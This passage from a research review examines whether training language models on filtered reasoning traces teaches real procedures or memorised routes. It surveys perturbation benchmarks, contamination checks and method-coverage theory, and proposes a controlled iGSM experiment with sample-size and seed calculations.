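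New traces also worked better than repeated ones. Training three times on the 39,623 correct traces used nearly as much computation as training once on all 138,264, but gave lower scores outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues found the reverse when the number of updates was fixed. Eight passes over 2,560 traces gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,480 gave 46.8%. Their student model was still learning to control very long traces, which may be why repetition helped it more.

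Reinforcement learning also changes which problems a model learns from. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, tries to close the generalization gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes RL's advantage to an implicit selection of medium-difficulty problems. GRPO does this automatically, since a problem gives no training signal when all attempts at it earn the same reward. When Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that the model never solved during GRPO, fewer traces remained, but scores outside mathematics improved.

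### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think larger sets help because they contain more of the rarely used solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each trace, then merged the labels into a list of 138 methods, ranging from arithmetic and factoring to generating functions, invariants and colouring arguments. A few methods were very common, but most were rare.

The researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a set. Eight traces per problem from the GRPO-trained model covered 132 methods, and one trace per problem covered 101. Some of this increase comes from the larger number of traces alone. A method found in 0.2% of traces appears about 35 times in a set of 17,000 and about 280 times in a set eight times as large, so it passes the threshold only in the larger set, even though it is equally common in both.

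Hou and colleagues also tested the effect of rare methods more directly, by comparing a model trained on traces that used only the common methods with one trained on the usual mixture.

| Test | Training traces | Uses of rare methods | Uses in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Common methods only | 455 | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Usual mixture | 550 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | Common methods only | 431 | 21 |
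| MMLU-Pro+ | Usual mixture | 589 | 84 |

The model trained without any rare-method traces still used rare methods often, so it must have learned them in pretraining. But on MMLU-Pro, only 9% of those uses were in correct answers, compared with 20% for the other model. This fits the idea that training on rare methods makes a model better at using them. However, the researchers do not report the two models' overall accuracy, so the other model may simply have been better at everything.

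### A theorem about method coverage

Hou and colleagues also proved a result about a very simple language model in a setting where each question has $K$ correct answers. Each answer stands for a method and has its own clue. A training question usually contains many of these clues, so any of several methods works, but a test question contains only one clue, so only one method works.

Let $p_k$ be the share of SFT examples for a question that use method $k$. The theorem covers common and very rare methods:

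$$p_k \ge \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} = O(K^{-3}), \qquad\quad p_k \le \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The theorem holds for large $K$, but an example with 100 methods gives a rough idea of the thresholds. A method that appears in at least 22% of the examples would work reliably on questions that require it, and one that appears in 1% or less would fail at least half the time. For reinforcement learning, the error is $O(K^{-3})$ whichever methods the test requires. The reward is the same for every correct answer, so the model learns every method equally well, while SFT gives most weight to the methods that are most common in its examples.

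The proof does not directly explain why larger sets worked better. It depends on the share of examples that use a method, and sampling eight traces instead of one from the same model leaves that share unchanged on average. The proof's simple model also starts with no preference among methods, so reinforcement learning does not favour any of them. But a real model starts with strong preferences, and Xiong and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers can make its solutions less varied over time.

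The proof also assumes that the model already knows every method. The model's final layer links each clue to the right answer from the start and stays fixed during training. Training only teaches the model which parts of the question to attend to. In this setting, neither SFT nor reinforcement learning teaches a new method, and generalisation improves only because the model uses its existing methods more evenly.

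### What the base model could already do

The experiments with real models are harder to interpret because good results in a new subject could come from a newly learned procedure or from readier use of what the model already knew. The Countdown traces help separate the two because they contain problem-solving habits but almost no mathematics. On MATH500, Qwen3-14B-Base gained 13.7 points from training on Countdown traces, or 79% of the 17.3 points it gained from mathematics traces with thinking. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which is larger but started with much lower mathematics scores, gained 0.8 points from Countdown traces, or 3% of the 26.6 points it gained from mathematics traces with thinking.

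The Qwen model seems to have had most of the mathematics it needed for this test but lacked the habit of using it patiently. InternLM needed traces about mathematics, which may have taught it new methods or helped it recall ones it had rarely used. Its scores do not show which. Countdown traces did raise InternLM's score on MMLU-Pro from 34.3% to 47.5%, so it was not generally unable to learn from them.

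Some of the gains came so quickly that they are unlikely to be new knowledge. Google's Gemma3-27B-Base scored 26.3% on MATH500 before training and 65.3% after only 20 updates, when it had seen about 5,000 traces once each. A base model can fail such a test merely by not giving its answer in the required form. The results from Ren and colleagues and Hou and colleagues show that SFT on filtered traces can improve performance well beyond the training subject. But because they report average accuracy, not pass@k, they don't show how much of the improvement was new ability.

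## Which tests on unseen problems can tell a procedure from a memorised route?

A test problem is most useful when a sound procedure, a memorised route and a wrong rule each give a different answer. Suppose a model trained on 16/64 must reduce 16/68. Dividing top and bottom by 4 gives 4/17, repeating the stored answer gives 1/4, and cancelling the 6s gives 1/8. Few published tests separate all three explanations. The table shows the answer expected under each explanation.

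| Test | Sound procedure | Memorised route | Wrong rule that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers | Accuracy stays the same | Exact text fails, but a template with gaps for numbers passes | Depends on the numbers |
| Small edit that defeats the old method | The method changes | The old method or old answer returns | The rule's answer, usually wrong |
| Paraphrase, paired with a change of meaning | Same answer, then the new right answer | Old answer both times | Same answer, then a new wrong one |
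| Longer problems | Accuracy falls slowly | Accuracy collapses beyond the training length | Errors multiply with each use of the rule |
| Other subjects | Some improvement | No improvement | The error may appear there too |
| Problems written after training | Same accuracy as on equally hard old ones | Lower accuracy | Same accuracy as on equally hard old ones |
| Open problems | Some successes | No successes | Proofs that fail when someone checks them |

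Researchers have to give a model the same test before and after training to find out whether training taught it a procedure or only made it use one it already had.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers to make 50 new test sets. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were reproducing steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

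They also pointed to the spread of scores, such as a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma-2-9B's best and worst sets. Chance alone can produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically span about 18 points, or less if some questions are much easier than others.

The average drop is also weaker evidence than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and estimated the effect of the rewriting with

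$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_q$$

$V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ allows for the difficulty of template $q$. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so a question containing 12 and 300 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.6. Without the $\gamma$ term, the rewriting had a significant effect on only eight of the 20 models. The new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and including $\gamma$ removed the effect in four of those eight. The researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

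Passing this test doesn't prove much either, since a model could do so by putting the new numbers into a memorised template. Mirzadeh and colleagues learned more by adding irrelevant details to the problems. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65 percentage points.

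The kiwi error more likely comes from a wrong rule that transfers, such as "use every number in the question", than from memorised solutions, because the models carried out a new calculation. That rule works on ordinary GSM8K questions, which rarely include numbers the answer does not need. Neither an outcome filter nor a step filter would remove the rule, because every step it produces on those questions is valid.

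A later paper, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), uses the same 100 questions. It describes seven kinds of edit to them, each at five levels of strength, so that researchers can see how a model's errors change as the edits get stronger.

### Small edits that defeat the old method

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while a hard edit changes only a little text but makes the original method fail. The problems came from both the MATH training set and its test set, so accuracy on the two can be compared. The table shows accuracy for five of the 18 models tested.

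| Model | Training-set problems, original | Training-set problems, simple edit | Test-set problems, original | Test-set problems, simple edit | All problems, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% | 10.0% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 39.4% |
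| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 78.5% |

MetaMath-13B lost 25 points when annotators made simple edits to training-set problems, but none when they edited test-set problems. If the edits had made the problems harder, its score should have fallen on both sets. The model must have memorised solutions to training problems so closely that it could not adapt them to a new number. The same pattern is weaker in the next three models and absent in o1-mini.

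The hard edits lowered every model's accuracy, but this drop is less informative. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that these edits confound difficulty with the type of change. The annotators deliberately chose edits that require more advanced methods, so a model with a sound but limited procedure would also do worse.

The kind of error is better evidence of memorisation than the number of errors. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, they are chosen in order and the second person must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its wrong attempts, it replaced the new condition with the old one and answered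 1/12. After checking 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors on hard versions of problems when it could solve an easier version.

Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard*, a page that collects published scores, lists results from February 2026 for small open models. DeepMath scored 53.0% on the hard edits without further training and 54.5% after GRPO. Qwen2.5 scored 33.7% both before and after, and Llama-3.1 scored 13.3% both times. A score on 279 problems has a standard error of up to 3 points, so these results show no sign that rewarding answers with GRPO helped.

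Logic puzzles can be changed without becoming harder. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. The best models scored almost perfectly on the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The models often answered an altered puzzle with the solution to the original.

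Some of these errors may come from the puzzles themselves. In one, a dog crosses a river without a bridge on a hot, rainy day and does not get "a single fur wet". In the multiple-choice version, the solver must decide which is more likely, a frozen river or a bald dog. The heat makes a frozen river unlikely, but a reader could reasonably find both options odd.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on real riddles and altered versions of them. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so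 the altered riddles were not inherently harder.

The models may have made these errors because they recalled particular riddles, or because they had learned a rule that anything worded like a riddle has a trick. To test for recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Better recall of a riddle predicted higher accuracy on that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) but lower accuracy on its altered version (0.76). A general habit of looking for tricks would not by itself produce that difference between riddles, so memorisation probably played some part.

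The models in that experiment answered with extended thinking turned off and gave only a one-sentence explanation. Longer reasoning might have corrected many errors, but it did not reliably do so in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Ten reasoning models averaged only 28% accuracy on that paper's 158 subtly edited Chinese questions. When the prompt included the correct answer, the average rose to 85%. The models still rejected the supplied answer 15% of the time, which suggests either that the familiar version was hard to ignore or that some of the official answers were debatable.

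### Paraphrases paired with changes of meaning

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave grade-school problems to three students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They selected problems that each student could solve without writing a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They then paraphrased each problem, which should leave the answer unchanged, or changed one number in it, which should change the answer, and again allowed ten attempts. The table shows the English results.

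| Student | Old answer after the number changed, no trace | Old answer after the number changed, with trace | Right answer after paraphrase, no trace | Right answer after paraphrase, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Writing a trace made the students less likely to return the old answer, and with a trace they almost always stayed correct when a problem was paraphrased. This is good evidence that the traces help the students solve these problems. The rate of old answers also overstates memorisation, because about 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged. If the largest student solved all of those problems, it wrongly gave the old answer on about 11% of the rest when it wrote a trace. With ten attempts per problem, some of those matches could be coincidences.

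The results without traces need a control that Liu and colleagues did not report, a second set of attempts at the same problems with the wording unchanged. A student that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it would fail a second set of ten 35% of the time. Some of the apparent damage from paraphrasing may therefore be chance. The researchers also counted only how often the student repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one. A student that wrongly cancels the 6s in 16/68 and answers 1/8 would look as though it had adapted correctly.

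Larger changes of wording can lower accuracy much more. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) compares twelve models' accuracy on computing problems before and after other AI agents rewrote them. On problems for which fast algorithms exist, average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4%. On one family of graph problems, it fell from 99.0% to 46.7% once the familiar textbook phrasing was gone. This suggests that the models often recognised a standard problem by its wording. But the agents were trying to make the problems harder for models, so the drop also reflects how well the agents searched for difficult versions.

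*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) combines several tests into one label for each problem that a model always solves in its original form. Six kinds of rewrite, including new names, distracting details and typing errors, keep the answer the same. A seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that it has no solution. With $a_0$ as accuracy on the original and $a_\phi$ as accuracy on rewrites of kind $\phi$, the label depends on

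$$\Delta = \max_\phi\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

The model's success counts as robust if $\Delta$, the largest of seven drops in success rate, is at most 0.10, and as spurious if it is at least 0.25. Including contradictory problems is a good idea, since a model that follows a memorised route will usually answer them anyway. But because $\Delta$ is the largest drop, bad luck alone can get a model's success labelled spurious. This would happen 34% of the time to a model that has a 95% chance of success on every rewrite and makes eight attempts at each kind.

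### Longer problems and other subjects

Longer problems test whether a model can keep applying a method beyond familiar examples. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened word problems by adding clauses. In one example, a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute costs $36. If the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the call costs $31. A further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes makes it $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 makes it $18. Accuracy fell faster with each added clause. They took this as evidence of pattern matching, but each clause can also interact with the earlier ones, so the difficulty need not rise in equal steps.

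A problem generator such as iGSM gives better control over length. Puduppully and colleagues' model solved many problems longer than any it had trained on, which memorised solutions cannot explain. But it scored only 58% on problems with 23 operations. If every operation had the same small chance of error, its accuracy at 15 operations would imply a score of about 98%. Its procedure therefore became less reliable beyond the lengths in its training data. Longer problems also make wrong rules easier to detect, because a shortcut that gives the right value half the time will be right in all of four independent uses in only 6% of problems.

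Transfer to other subjects, such as the gain in competition mathematics from training on Countdown, is stronger evidence that the model hasn't just memorised a narrow route than that its steps are valid, because bad habits can transfer along with good ones.

### New problems and contamination checks

A model cannot have seen the solution to a problem written after its training ended. New problems are useful because old tests are often both contaminated and too easy. According to Vals AI's *MATH 500*, the company stopped testing new models on that set because scores had stopped rising. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January 2026, at 96.4%.

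Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the test problems or close copies appear in the training data. In task contamination, the training data contains many other examples of the same task. Testing on a new competition problem avoids test-data contamination but not task contamination, because solving it may only require applying a familiar method to new details.

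*MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven recent competitions. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the top 1% of human participants. Epoch AI, a research institute, placed such problems on a single difficulty scale. Public models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved over 67% of those rated 6 or 7. Recalling exact solutions could not produce scores nearly this high, but the scores don't measure how much the models relied on standard competition techniques.

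Comparing new problems with old ones also requires the two sets to be equally difficult. If a model scores 90% on last year's competition and 80% on this year's, the new problems may be harder. Human results from both years can help adjust for a difference in difficulty.

Researchers can test whether a model has seen an old problem by asking it to complete the question from its opening words, as Fascendini and colleagues did. A near-exact continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Failure is only weak evidence that the problem is new to the model, which may have learned a solution from a translation or a paraphrase. Researchers who train their own models can do better by searching the training traces for similar problems. They should look for shared solution structures as well as shared wording, because a model can use a template even when no sentence matches.

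### Open problems

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 previously unsolved mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

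Computer-checked proofs rule out invalid steps as well as stored solutions. A digit-cancelling trick could not pass the check, however well it worked on familiar examples. The Xena Project (November 2026) reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

These results show that at least one model can combine known methods into valid new arguments. The model may still have memorised many of the methods, as mathematicians do. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. We can't tell which filter, if any, was responsible without a second model trained the same way except for the filter.

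### An experiment that compares the filters

iGSM is a good basis for such a comparison because its generator can supply new problems of any length and a program can check every step. The training data would need plenty of flawed positives, or an outcome filter and a step filter would keep almost the same traces. On long problems, about a third of the invalid traces from Puduppully and colleagues' model reached the right answer. If half of a teacher's traces are valid and a third of the rest reach the right answer, every six attempts yield on average three valid traces, one flawed positive and two wrong answers. With 24,000 training problems and one trace for each, the four training sets would look like this.

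| Training set | Valid traces | Flawed positives | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step filter | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome filter | 18,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| No filter | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Swapped traces | 24,000, each from another problem | 0 | 0 |

The researchers would use only problems for which the teacher had written all three kinds of trace at similar lengths, so that every set could contain the same problems, with traces from the same teacher. For the swapped set, they would exchange valid traces between problems with the same number of operations and follow each trace with the correct answer to its new problem. This matching removes the usual side effects of filtering, such as losing hard problems, so the experiment tests what the student learns from the traces. A developer with a fixed sampling budget would also need to know how many traces each filter discards.

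All the students would start from the same small pretrained model. That base model would take every test without further training, with a few worked examples in its prompt to show the answer format. It would also make many attempts at each problem, to show what it could already do. Since iGSM has only 23 possible answers, 64 random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time, so an attempt should count only if its answer is correct and its trace is valid.

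The salt marsh problem shows how to design a test question. In its original form, the number of manatees and the number of salivary glands are both 21, so a solver that mistakenly adds the number of manatees, rather than salivary glands, to the number of ilea still gets the right answer of 14.

Suppose each manatee has 17 ilea instead of 18, and one more salivary gland than the marsh has manatees. The marsh still has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, so there are 20 manatees with 21 glands each, and the correct answer is 20 × (21 + 17), or 1 modulo 23. A solver that uses the number of manatees in place of the number of glands gets 20 × (20 + 17), or 4. A solver that recalls the old answer gives 14. A template that ignores "one more" would also give 4, but its trace would list 20 glands per manatee, so the checking program could tell the two errors apart.

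Each student would take four tests:

1. Training problems with new names and numbers but the same dependency graph.
2. Training problems with a small edit that makes the old steps wrong.
3. Paraphrases of training problems, paired with versions whose meaning has changed. The unchanged problems would serve as a control for luck.
4. New problems with 16 to 23 operations, when no training problem has more than 15.

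If valid steps help to teach a procedure, students trained on the step-filtered set should lead by the most on the small edits and the longer problems. They may not lead at all on problems with new numbers, where a template is enough. If flawed positives teach bad habits, students trained on the outcome-filtered set should give answers like the 4 above more often than those trained on the step-filtered set. Equal gains from all four sets, including the swapped one, would suggest the content of the traces hardly mattered. If those gains were also limited to problems that the base model sometimes solved validly, elicitation would be the best explanation.

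The researchers could then train all the students on unrelated instructions and repeat the tests, because later training revealed weaknesses in Sheikh's models that immediate tests had missed.

### How many problems and training runs?

Many published comparisons use too few problems to detect a moderate difference. On a 30-problem test, the standard error can reach 9 points. *RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 86.7% after the 2024 AIME problems were rewritten, a difference of two problems out of 30.

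For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$, the number of problems needed is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

If two models are tested on different problems and both score near 50%, detecting a 5-point difference between them takes about 1,570 problems per model. If they are tested on the same problems, and only 20% of those are solved by one model but not the other, about 630 are enough.

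The unseen problems should come from different templates. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions, but they are 50 versions of each of only 100 templates, and a model that solves one version usually solves the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the effective number of independent questions is $5000/(1 + 49 \times 0.5)$, or about 196. Długosz and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.

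Comparing every pair of the four training sets would take six tests, and a strict correction for that many would raise the number of problems required from 1,570 to about 2,420. The researchers could avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, between the step filter and the outcome filter on the small edits.

More test problems cannot make up for too few training runs, because two students trained on the same traces from different random seeds will score differently. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and every student is tested on the same 1,600 problems. With one seed per training set, the chance of detecting a real 5-point difference is only about 37%. Five seeds per training set, or 20 training runs in total, would raise the chance to about 80%.

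Longer problems may need far more runs. Two of Puduppully and colleagues' runs differed by about ten points at 23 operations. This suggests a standard deviation of around 7, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much variation, five seeds per training set would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, but detecting a 5-point difference would take around 50.
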